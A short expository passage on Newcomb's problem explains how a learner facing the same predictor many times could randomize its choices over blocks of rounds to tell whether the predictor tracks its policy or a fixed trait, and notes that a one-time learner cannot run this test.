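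A learner that meets the same predictor repeatedly can test what the prediction depends on by randomly assigning one-boxing or two-boxing to long blocks of rounds, as it could with the choices in the Harvard game. If the predictor tracks the learner's policy, one-boxing will average about $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $1,000. If the predictor relies on a fixed trait of the learner, the opaque box will have the same contents in every round, and two-boxing will be exactly $1,000 ahead. A learner that meets the predictor only once can't run this experiment and has to decide using what it knows about how the predictor works.
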